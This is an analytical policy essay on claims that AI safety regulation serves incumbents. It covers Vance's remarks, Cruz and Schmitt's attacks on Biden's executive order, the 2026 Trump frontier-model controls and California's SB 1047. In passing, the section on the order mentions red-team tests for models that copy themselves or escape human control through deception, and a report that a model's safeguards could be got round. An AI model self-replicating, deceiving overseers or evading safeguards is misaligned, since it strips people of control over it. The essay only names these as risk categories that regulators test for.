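Within weeks, several writers attributed a harsher charge to Vance. GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions* reported that he claimed technology companies used existential risk as a lobbying tactic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39* said he had accused Big Tech of overstating risks to justify rules that would stifle competition. Nicholas Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, took him to mean that AI companies were playing up the risk of catastrophe to win regulations that suited them. The AI policy newsletter Transformer summarised his worry as regulatory capture.

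At the hearing, Vance did not mention existential risk or regulatory capture, and he did not say that anyone had overstated anything. Ted Cruz had come much closer to doing so in his opening statement that morning, when he spoke of governments that "overstated risk in order to protect incumbent operators". The harsher readings of Vance have some basis, since he plainly distrusted the executives. But the difference matters for policy, because someone who holds the view in the transcript could support a safety rule that spares newcomers, while someone who thinks the risks are a lobbying tactic has no reason to support any safety rule. The Center for AI Safety, one of the groups critics accused of serving the labs, helped spread the harsher reading even though it left less room for the center's own proposals.

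A supporter of fast AI development who posted as Tetsuo quoted Vance as saying "the solution is open source" at the hearing, but VentureBeat could not find the line in the transcript and thought it might be a summary. Bindu Reddy, who runs the AI company Abacus AI, wrote "Vance NAILS IT!" and added that the solution was, of course, open source.

The line almost certainly comes from a post on X four months earlier. Fierce Network's *What the Trump win means for open source AI* dates the post to March 2024 and reports that Vance called open source "the solution" to left-wing bias taking over the information economy. Google had released its Gemini model the month before, and users found that it drew black Vikings and a woman pope when asked for historical figures. *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI*, from Senator Lummis's office, records that Vance and two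 other Republican senators demanded an explanation.

Vance's post was about political bias, and his hearing remark was about competition. Both concerns lead to support for open-weight models, which is probably why people conflated them. Fortune (2024) did so in a single sentence on 30 July, making Vance appear to offer open source as an answer to the safety dangers that executives described. He had not done that in the post or at the hearing.

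Open source is a fairly good answer to bias. Anyone who dislikes a downloaded model's politics can retrain it or choose a version made by someone else. But a new open-weight model still has whatever leanings its developer gave it, and many people will never change them. Open source also does nothing about misuse, a risk the Center for AI Safety complained in its newsletter that Vance had dismissed.

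Wright (2024) pointed out in *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs' Populist* that Vance wanted light regulation partly to help America beat China, but the open models he favoured were helping Chinese developers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had said in March that most Chinese models were based on Meta's Llama. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fierce Network that there was "intellectual schizophrenia" among conservatives who wanted to use open source to discipline Big Tech at home but also keep such systems from China.

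The Biden administration was not trying to restrict open models that summer. The Commerce Department concluded in a report on 30 July that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time, but that officials should watch for new dangers.

### Lina Khan and the case against Google

Vance was one of the few Republicans who praised Lina Khan, Biden's chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Khan had sued Amazon as a monopoly and was unpopular with much of the tech industry. The Los Angeles Times (2024) quotes Vance as saying she was one of the few people in the administration "doing a pretty good job".

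Vance was hostile to Google before the dispute about AI safety. According to Roll Call, he filed a brief in 2021 supporting a lawsuit by Ohio's attorney general that asked a court to declare Google a public utility. He later called for the company to be broken up. In March 2024 he told Fox News that it was one of the most dangerous companies in the world, citing left-wing bias.

Reporters found it strange that Vance wanted to break up Google but opposed rules for AI. Jon Lieber of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, described him to GZERO as a cross between "a tech bro" and a luddite. The two positions are mostly consistent if Vance's aim was to prevent a few companies from holding too much power, which is how Lieber also read him. A strong competition agency could use antitrust law against that power, while a new AI agency might add to it by requiring licences.

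Vance's position has two weak points. Khan, whom he admired for fighting monopolies, supported regulating AI, so she did not share his fear that AI rules would create them. He also used "incumbent" differently in the two arguments. In antitrust it meant Google, Amazon and Facebook, but the executives who had asked Congress for AI rules included Altman, whose company, OpenAI, was then one of the more serious threats to Google's search business in years. A rule that entrenched OpenAI might weaken Google, and breaking up Google would probably help OpenAI.

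Vance's support for Khan also set him apart from the investors who cheered his remark. In an agenda published six days before the hearing, Andreessen Horowitz complained that regulators were blocking big companies from buying startups, and Khan was the official most responsible for blocking those deals.

### Thiel, Andreessen and Sacks

Vance's connection to these investors began in 2011, when he heard Peter Thiel speak at Yale Law School. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had become one of Silicon Valley's best-known conservatives. Vance moved to San Francisco and worked at Mithril Capital, a fund Thiel co-founded. In 2020 he raised money for his own firm, Narya Capital. 404 Media's *AI Maxers Thrilled with Trump's Vice President Pick JD Vance* names Thiel, Marc Andreessen and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt among its backers.

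Wright, citing the New York Times, says that some guests at David Sacks's June fundraiser urged Trump to choose Vance as his running mate. Transformer reported that Peter Thiel, Sacks and Elon Musk had apparently all lobbied for Vance. Supporters of rapid AI development celebrated when Trump chose him. 404 Media noted that they shared two of Vance's beliefs: that big companies were promoting regulation for their own benefit, and that those companies and the government were putting left-wing ideology into AI.

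Wright thinks these friendships explain why Vance attacked Big Tech while opposing AI regulation. Thiel had invested in open-source AI companies, Musk had released the Grok chatbot openly, and Andreessen was among the most vocal advocates of open models. None of them would have minded seeing Microsoft and Google lose power, so Vance could take both positions without offending these backers.

Wright explains well why the positions were convenient but has no evidence that the investors caused them. Schmidt does not fit this account very well, since he had run the company Vance most wanted to break up and had been an early investor in Anthropic. Vance's support for Khan does not fit either, since venture capitalists disliked her merger policy. Vance had also been an investor himself, and he could have formed his view of incumbents from the complaints about larger competitors that startup investors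 often hear from founders.

### The Paris test

As vice president, Vance returned to the subject on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, an international meeting that had grown out of earlier ones on AI safety. He said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent (transcript in Roll Call, 2025). Seven months earlier he had expressed this as a personal worry about some executives, but in Paris he proposed it as a test for governments to apply.

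Vance also raised the argument about bias, which he had kept separate from the regulatory capture argument in 2024. The Christian Post quotes his warning against AI "dominated by massive players" who would use it to censor people or control their thoughts. The Daily Signal reports that he criticised the European Union's data protection law for failing to shield small firms from its compliance costs. Fortune (2025) reports that scores of countries signed a declaration calling for open, ethical and safe AI, but the United States did not. From the New World, a newsletter sympathetic to Vance, expected America to keep depending on "little tech and open source" for innovation.

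The question is a sensible one to ask of any company, and it is close to the first step Carpenter and Moss recommend, defining the public interest. But Vance offered no way of answering it, and the answer may be "both". A rule requiring developers to protect their models from theft could protect the public and also suit a lab that already employs a security team. The test is also one-sided, because it applies when a large company asks for a safety rule but not when it asks for lighter regulation. Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz had jointly called for lighter rules three months earlier, and the test would not have applied to that request.

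Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI before leaving in 2024, read the speech more hopefully than many people who worried about AI. In his *Emergency blog post*, he interpreted it as leaving room for light rules on extreme risks, since Vance had complained about excessive regulation and rules that served incumbents. He agreed that vigilance about capture was sensible, but noted that chief executives and their staff kept warning of catastrophe even though they had little incentive to do so under the new administration. He added that a credible international report on the risks now existed and seemed well protected from industry influence.

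Brundage's point about incentives is a good reply to the pretext claim, because a company that invents dangers to win favours should stop once the government starts punishing such talk. The point fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic kept asking for rules even though Sacks attacked it for doing so, whereas OpenAI's Sam Altman turned against prior approval within three months of the speech. The international report is stronger evidence than either company's behaviour, because its authors included many academics with no products to sell.

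### From Paris to 2026

In March 2025, Vance spoke in Washington at the American Dynamism Summit, an Andreessen Horowitz event. A reporter had suggested after Paris that there was tension between the technology optimists and the populists around Trump. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Vance called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and said the worry rested on a faulty premise. Vance remained suspicious of AI developers' politics, though. At a Bitcoin conference later that year, he discussed the saying that crypto is a right-wing technology and AI a left-wing or even communist one. eWeek's *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In* quotes him as saying that smart left-wing people in technology tend to be drawn to AI. He thought the saying might be too simple but had some truth in it.

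The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine*, published in June 2026, found it unclear how Vance's thinking might translate into policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford told the magazine he was not surprised that the administration lacked a plan for AI's effects on work, because no country seemed to have one. Vance had promised in Paris that AI would be a tool for workers and would not replace them, but Brundage had thought this would be harder to do than to say.

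That June, the administration ordered Anthropic to switch off two models, a far heavier intervention than Biden's reporting rule. The Paris test barely applied, because the pressure came from the government and the restriction fell on one of the supposed incumbents. Vance's 2024 concern was about companies that ask for rules, so it provides no guidance on what a government should do when it becomes alarmed by a model for its own reasons.

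That September, Vance told Bryce Crawford, a Christian podcaster, that there was some "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around certain AI practices, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). He was uncomfortable with people treating AI as a person and with some of its uses, not with competition. Axios contrasted this with the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and data centres. His unease was closer to the danger he had described in July 2024, when he imagined chatbots so believable that predators could use them on children, than to anything he had said about incumbents.

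## Senate Republicans against Biden's executive order

At the July 2024 hearing where Vance worried about incumbents, two of his Republican colleagues went further. Eric Schmitt of Missouri accused the Biden administration and Big Tech of an "unholy alliance" to keep new competitors out of the market. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, said that some of the officials writing AI guidance had recently worked for the companies they wanted to regulate. Both senators were attacking Biden's October 2023 executive order and several bills. Much of what they said can be checked against the order's text.

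### From the "unholy alliance" to the "takeover"

According to Miller's transcript, Schmitt said that only the largest companies could comply with sweeping regulations, and that he believed Big Tech supported them for this reason. Carpenter and Moss warn against inferring intent from advantage in this way, and Schmitt offered no other evidence and named no company that had asked for a rule. He also feared that the administration's work on AI was a "backdoor attempt" to silence its political opponents, but that would probably not be a motive for Microsoft or OpenAI, only for officials.

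In his opening statement, Cruz said the order and many of the bills would protect giant companies through "supposedly optional best practices", and that some of the officials writing those practices hoped to go back to the same companies. He said the whole approach rested on "hysterical doomsday prophecies".

Not every Republican on the committee agreed. John Thune of South Dakota, who became Senate majority leader six months later, used the hearing to promote a bill that set safety guardrails for the riskiest uses of AI without requiring government approval. Its sponsors included three other Republicans and several Democrats.

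Cruz gave the fullest version of his charge on 31 July 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee met to vote on AI bills (*Executive Session*, 2024). His prepared remarks, which the committee's Republicans released as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, allege a three-step process. Rich AI entrepreneurs and their corporate allies first hype their inventions as uniquely dangerous. Their companies then "systematically place former employees inside the government" to write frameworks and bills. Finally, the companies applaud the new bureaucracy. Cruz called this regulatory capture, "a tale as old as time", and said that Congress would be protecting incumbents "wittingly".

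Cruz's argument combines the claims about motive, effect and pretext. He left out the safety groups and gave their role to the government itself. He also expected consultants and contractors to gain the most, which has little to do with AI companies wanting to keep out rivals.

Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the most prominent bill that week. The bill would have given a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test models and write voluntary guidelines. But Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) found that small technology companies supported the institute too, and Meta had reason to fear rules that favoured closed models. Companies might also welcome voluntary guidelines in the hope of avoiding compulsory ones. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, but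 Congress never passed it.

Cruz proposed replacing the bill with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order. His amendment would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. The committee adopted several of his other amendments, including one against federal guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way".

In the same speech, Cruz praised the Take It Down Act, his bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which requires platforms to remove intimate deepfakes when a victim complains. The act became law in 2025 and has no exemption for small platforms, so it too imposes a compliance cost on newcomers. Cruz accepted that cost because he thought the harm was real. His objection to the order therefore depended more on his belief that the larger dangers were "all theoretical" than on who would bear the burden.

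### The pledge to repeal the order

Republicans promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order in their party platform, which the platform committee adopted three days before the July hearing. They objected that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the development of AI, and promised instead to support AI rooted in free speech and human flourishing. The platform does not mention incumbents, startups or open source. Trump had made much the same promise in Iowa in December 2023, when he talked about AI and censorship.

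The complaint about ideology at least concerned something in the order. In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden told agencies to use AI policy to advance equity and civil rights, which one can oppose without having any view on biological weapons. But those provisions are separate from the duties on developers of powerful models, and a president who disliked only the equity provisions could have removed them and kept the developers' duties. By promising to repeal the whole order, the party tied the reporting rules to a cultural dispute that did not involve the frontier labs.

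### What the order required

Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies. The main duties on AI developers were in section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies training or planning to train a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the government about the work and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they guarded those weights.

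The third duty was to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. These included tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws or copy itself. Until the government published guidance on testing, companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to get permission before training or releasing a model, so a company could release a model even after reporting an alarming result.

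To count as a dual-use foundation model under the order, a model had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security or public health. The order's examples were weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Disinformation and bias are not among them, although Cruz's speech listed both alongside human extinction as things the new bureaucracy was supposed to prevent.

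Because capabilities are hard to measure in advance, the order also set interim thresholds. The main one was 10²⁶ training operations, and a lower one of 10²³ applied to models trained mostly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who owned a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second had to report that as well. A cluster of that size, running constantly at its maximum, would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Building one in 2024 would have taken between 50,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's best widely used chips and cost billions of dollars.

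### Whom it reached in 2024

No publicly known general-purpose model released in 2024 passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released eight days before Cruz's speech, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. The duty to report planned training applied somewhat more widely, because several companies were preparing larger runs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly and estimated that the rule would cover no more than about 15 companies.

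The claim about the order's effect is therefore weak for its first year. Schmitt was right that large companies can comply more easily, but the main threshold required reports from almost no one except a few of the richest companies in the world. A report also costs little compared with a training run that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

The biological threshold is a partial exception. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a startup that former Meta researchers had founded the year before, announced a model for designing proteins. The company reported that training the largest version took about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold for biological data. A newcomer was therefore one of the few developers that the order appears to have covered that year. It had raised $142 million, and it had to file information rather than wait for approval, but the case shows that a compute threshold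 can apply to a small company with an unusual product.

Critics also had some reason to distrust how the order might be applied later. It required the Commerce Department to redefine the thresholds and keep updating them, so officials could have raised them as computing got cheaper or lowered them to cover more companies. Cruz's phrase about supposedly optional guidance fits one provision well. Section 4.3 required the Department of Homeland Security to build the government's voluntary framework for AI risk into guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Officials then had to take steps to make those guidelines mandatory where appropriate.

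The order also contained provisions that an alliance with Big Tech would have left out. It told agencies to address the risk that dominant firms would use their control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data against competitors. It encouraged the Federal Trade Commission, then led by Lina Khan, to consider using its powers to keep the AI market fair. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. To help small businesses, the order offered up to $2 million in prize money to organisations that train startups. It also included a pilot programme to give researchers access to computing power. This support was far too small to change who could afford to build a frontier model, but nothing suggests that the large companies had asked for any of these provisions.

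Schmitt could have found better evidence in the advisory board on AI safety that the order created. The 22 members named by the homeland security department in April 2024 included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as well as civil rights leaders and academics. Neither Meta nor any startup known for open-weight models had a seat. The board could only advise, and it dealt with infrastructure rather than licences, but a senator could still fairly complain about whose views reached the administration.

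### The study of open-weight models

The order required the Commerce Department to consult the public on open-weight models and report within 270 days, but it did not restrict them. Section 4.6 mentions both their "substantial benefits to innovation" and the danger that users could remove a model's safeguards.

The department published its report on 30 July 2024, the day before Cruz accused the administration of protecting incumbents. The report found no case yet for restrictions. It judged open models by their marginal risk compared with closed models and existing technology, and Perault of Andreessen Horowitz later recommended the same marginal-risk standard. It advised the government to collect evidence about the most capable open models, check it against agreed warning signs, and act only if the risks grew, for instance by limiting access to a particular class of model.

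The report is the strongest single piece of evidence against the claim that the order was meant to suppress open source. An administration that wanted to shield OpenAI and Google from open competitors could have used the report to call for immediate restrictions. The order had asked for regulatory recommendations, and security worries about China would have justified them. The report proposed monitoring instead. That could have led to restrictions later, as investors in open models feared, but they would have depended on evidence of danger.

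### Who moved, and who helped write it

Cruz said that companies "systematically" placed former employees in government, but he named no one. A senior Republican aide made the same allegation to Axios the day before the vote, and the only evidence was that the administration had hired people from the tech industry. Almost any government that wanted staff who understood AI would do the same. Supporting Cruz's claim would require evidence that companies chose the people, or that the hires wrote rules to suit their old employers.

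The clearest example of someone from a lab is Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whom the Commerce Department appointed to lead safety work at the AI Safety Institute. He arrived in April 2024, almost six months after Biden signed the order, so his work there could not have shaped it. Elizabeth Kelly fits the other half of Cruz's accusation better. She worked on the order as a White House economic adviser, became the institute's first director and joined Anthropic in 2025. The Commerce Department credited her with the parts of the order on competition, privacy and workers. A company may hire a former official as a reward, but it may equally want people who know how Washington works.

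The officials most responsible for the order came from outside the AI companies. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw it, was a veteran Democratic aide and a critic of large technology platforms. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, came from a research centre at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up.

Cruz did not describe the RAND Corporation's reported influence on the order in July. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, a think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s, had played a key part in drafting the order, including the reporting requirements for powerful models. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological risks. A spokesman did not dispute that RAND staff had been involved. In October 2023, Politico had reported that Open Philanthropy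 was also paying for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through a fellowship programme.

The reports are evidence of influence, and they are much more specific than anything the two senators offered. Part of the order was close to what a well-funded philanthropic network wanted, and people from that network helped to write it. Regulatory capture, however, requires influence that comes from the industry and serves it. Open Philanthropy did not sell AI. Its main donor, Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, which gave it some link to the industry, but the provisions that RAND reportedly worked on required Anthropic to disclose information and did not protect it. The reports describe a successful lobby with a large donor, which is close to the modest version of Sacks's charge.

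### The letter about a British research centre

In November 2024, two weeks after the election, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British safety non-profit that studies how governments should handle advanced AI. He said the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That law requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a government, to register and disclose the relationship.

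Cruz was responding to a conference in San Francisco that the Centre was hosting with Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body. He said the Centre had engaged in political activities by commenting on federal AI policy, speaking at a Senate forum, and sending staff to lobby in Washington. He added that it appeared to have helped shape a federal draft on the misuse of powerful models, because the draft cites the Centre several times. Purely academic work is exempt from registration, but he argued that any lobbying would disqualify the Centre from that exemption.

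The letter shows that the Centre tried to influence American policy, as the Centre itself had reported, but offers much less evidence of whom it was acting for. Cruz cited the Centre's foreign directors, its research collaborations with the British institute and an American branch with only a "virtual office", but no instruction or payment from the British government. The Centre's largest known donor was Open Philanthropy, an American foundation. Cruz was also unclear about the Centre's role, calling it the principal of a foreign agent in one place and asking in another when it registered as the agent of a foreign principal.

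Cruz asked for documents by 12 December. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Centre was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). The Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would answer, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*.

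The accusation changed a great deal between July and November. In July it was that American companies wanted protection from competitors. By November it was that European governments, academics and the "radical left" wanted to control what Americans could say, and that American AI companies were the victims. Cruz wrote that the experts who warned about AI defined the risks as disinformation, bias and harm to the environment. He cited an international report led by Yoshua Bengio, but that report also covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at length. Both versions of the accusation claim that safety was a pretext, and perhaps Cruz cared most about that claim.

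### Andreessen's meetings at the White House

In December 2024, after the Democrats had lost the election, Marc Andreessen accused the Biden administration of planning to limit AI to two or three large companies that the government would control and protect from competition. He said on Bari Weiss's podcast that officials had described this plan to him at meetings in Washington that May, and had told him not to fund AI startups because the government would not allow them to exist. According to Andreessen, when he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War. He said the meetings were so horrifying that he and Ben Horowitz decided to endorse Trump.

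Horowitz, who attended White House meetings with Andreessen, had already told a milder story in July, in which officials expected that few companies would be able to build large models. Both men said that officials talked about a market with very few companies, which is quite believable, since many people in the industry expected the same thing in early 2024. The accounts differ in that Andreessen described a ban rather than a forecast. A venture capitalist who hears an official say that a startup has no chance against a company spending billions might take it as an announcement of policy.

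Andreessen's explanation of the endorsement had also changed. In July he had called Biden's proposed tax on unrealised gains "the final straw". The change is a reason to be careful with details he first stressed after the election, though it does not show that he invented the meeting, since he may have had several reasons for the endorsement.

Buchanan disputed Andreessen's description when Ezra Klein of the New York Times raised it in a March 2025 interview. Neither account is enough to establish what was said. Andreessen did not name the people who made the remarks or say whether they included any of the three senior Biden officials the founders had met by July. His account relies on his own memory and, for part of it, his business partner's.

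The public record is more consistent with the forecast than with the ban. The order gave nobody the power to stop a startup from training a model, and the administration sent Congress no bill that would have done so. Two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models, which would be unlikely if the government planned to classify the mathematics. An official may still have said something like what Andreessen remembers, either carelessly or as a personal opinion, and the public record would not include a private remark of that kind.

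Even if Andreessen's account is entirely accurate, it does not describe regulatory capture as Stigler or Posner understood it. In his account, the government controls the firms and gives them a monopoly in return, which reverses the relationship Posner described. Andreessen did not say that any company had asked for this, so his account supports a claim about officials' intentions but not about Altman's or Amodei's.

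### Repeal, and the controls of June 2026

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had not yet finished its proposed reporting rule, so it is impossible to say how the reporting duty would have worked once many companies had passed the threshold.

The administration changed its view of powerful models within sixteen months. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House in May 2026 as preparing to become a gatekeeper for them. The immediate cause was a new class of models that could find security flaws in software very quickly and precisely, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public. Biden had asked developers for test results on this ability in his order two years earlier.

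Trump signed his own order on 2 June 2026. Under the text published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their skill at cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order calls this framework voluntary and says that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's order resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked.

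Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed export controls on Anthropic that the new order had not mentioned. They barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the company's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic took both models down and did not restore them until 1 July. Axios' *AI+ Government* said that Lutnick had effectively created a licensing regime that might extend to other labs. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing regime, because the decision followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds and came after customers had begun using the model. A report from Amazon that someone could get round the model's safeguards apparently prompted the controls.

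The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog concluded that export law fits a chatbot's future answers poorly. The Commerce Department might have had a stronger legal case if it could have put model weights on its list of controlled items, but the category for them came from a Biden rule that Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by the end of the month some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation.

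Schmitt had complained in 2024 that Biden's approach would "pick winners and losers". Biden's order required companies to report information, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July 2026 the government was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These restrictions may hurt small firms more than the reporting rule did, because a startup that builds on a frontier model can fall behind if a larger competitor is on the list of trusted partners. The restrictions also took away the labs' control over their own releases, first affecting Anthropic, which Republicans had most often accused of capture, and were not the result of the labs lobbying for protection.

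The Trump administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the scheme voluntary in name only. Conner's (2026) Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, also describes a de facto licensing system. The two judgments are not independent, since Conner has led technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. Even so, a worried Republican should have wanted answers to Conner's questions about which models the framework covers and who has access to it. A startup that wants to know whether Trump's framework favours its larger rivals cannot read the rules, whereas in 2024 Cruz could read Biden's thresholds in the Federal Register and argue about them.

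## California's SB 1047 as a test of who wanted the rules

In 2024 Congress mostly considered voluntary AI standards, which a company could endorse with few consequences, while California's Democratic legislature considered binding ones. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February, and it became the main American AI safety bill of the year. It matters for the Republican accusations because conservatives and investors called it regulatory capture too, and because the companies that supposedly wanted such rules had to say publicly whether they supported it.

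In June, a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned in *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) that the bill would help powerful firms stifle competition. He saw the "hidden hand of Big Tech" behind many state AI bills, working through trade associations and new, richly funded non-profits. A week later, Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture". In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), he expected large companies to use their lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions. Midha argued about the bill's effect, while the Heritage researcher also made claims about motive and alliance.

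### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. The bill also applied to a company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

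Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how it would test for critical harms. These included mass deaths from biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. The developer had to publish the plan with any secrets removed, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the bill did not create a licence, so the developer made that judgment itself.

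The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million minimum, a first fine could be about $10 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order before any harm occurred.

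SB 1047 would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting dangers to the state, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier in 2024, said in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that this would have prevented or exposed a 2022 incident in which, by his account, Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about the bill but said little about whistleblowers.

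Some of the bill's provisions went against incumbents' interests. Operators of very large computing clusters, such as Microsoft and Google, would have had to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also planned a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if a later budget funded it. A nine-member board would have approved changes to the thresholds. One seat was reserved for the open-source community, and nobody with a financial interest in a company the board regulated could serve. These rules do not make capture impossible, but the drafters had clearly considered it.

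### What the amendments changed

Many criticisms fit earlier versions of the bill better than the final one. The version that the state Senate passed 32–1 in May covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations and any model expected to perform as well as those. The journalist Timothy B. Lee explained in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* that progress in algorithms would have brought more and more models under that wording. A few years later, a startup could have matched the best model of 2024 at a fraction of the cost and still been covered by the bill.

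Wiener removed the performance test in June and added the $100 million condition. The Heritage researcher acknowledged the change but said the bill still burdened developers "with meager resources". That is hard to accept, because a developer that can spend $100 million on computing for one model does not have meager resources.

The argument then turned to whether startups were really exempt. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, circulated a letter saying that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) correctly replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury requires a deliberate lie. His claim that the state could sue only after a catastrophe was less accurate. Under the July text, the state could seek large penalties before any harm had happened, as Anthropic complained later that month.

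In its letter of 2 August, a16z (2024) gave three reasons why SB 1047 would cover startups. It said even early-stage companies routinely had training costs above $100 million, but its evidence was that some had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on computing for one model. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, although that threshold applied only to fine-tuning and those models had been trained from scratch. It also called it a virtual certainty that the thresholds would soon cover many startups because computing was getting cheaper, but the $100 million condition excluded models that cost less than that to train.

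The firm was right on other points. It noticed that the shutdown duty covered original models even after they had left the developer's control, so a company that released its weights might have had to shut down copies it no longer controlled. It also said that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests, and that nobody knew what "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe meant. The August amendments addressed all three objections by limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled, exempting the documents from disclosure, and requiring "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. They also removed the perjury provision, but the firm still opposed the bill.

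Anthropic had more influence on these changes than any other lab. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to stop prescribing safety methods, because nobody yet knew which ones worked, and to hold companies liable if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also asked legislators to drop a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Legislators dropped it, limited enforcement before harm occurred, and made the quality of a safety plan relevant to liability. But they kept the checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

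Some of Anthropic's requests would have helped newcomers. It proposed that the state be allowed to raise the computation threshold but not lower it, and that fine-tuning count only if it cost at least $10 million or a tenth of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Its request to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models is easier to regard with suspicion, because the section might have protected small customers from worse terms than large ones got. Anthropic said the section had nothing to do with catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the market. The final bill does not contain the section.

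### Where the parties stood

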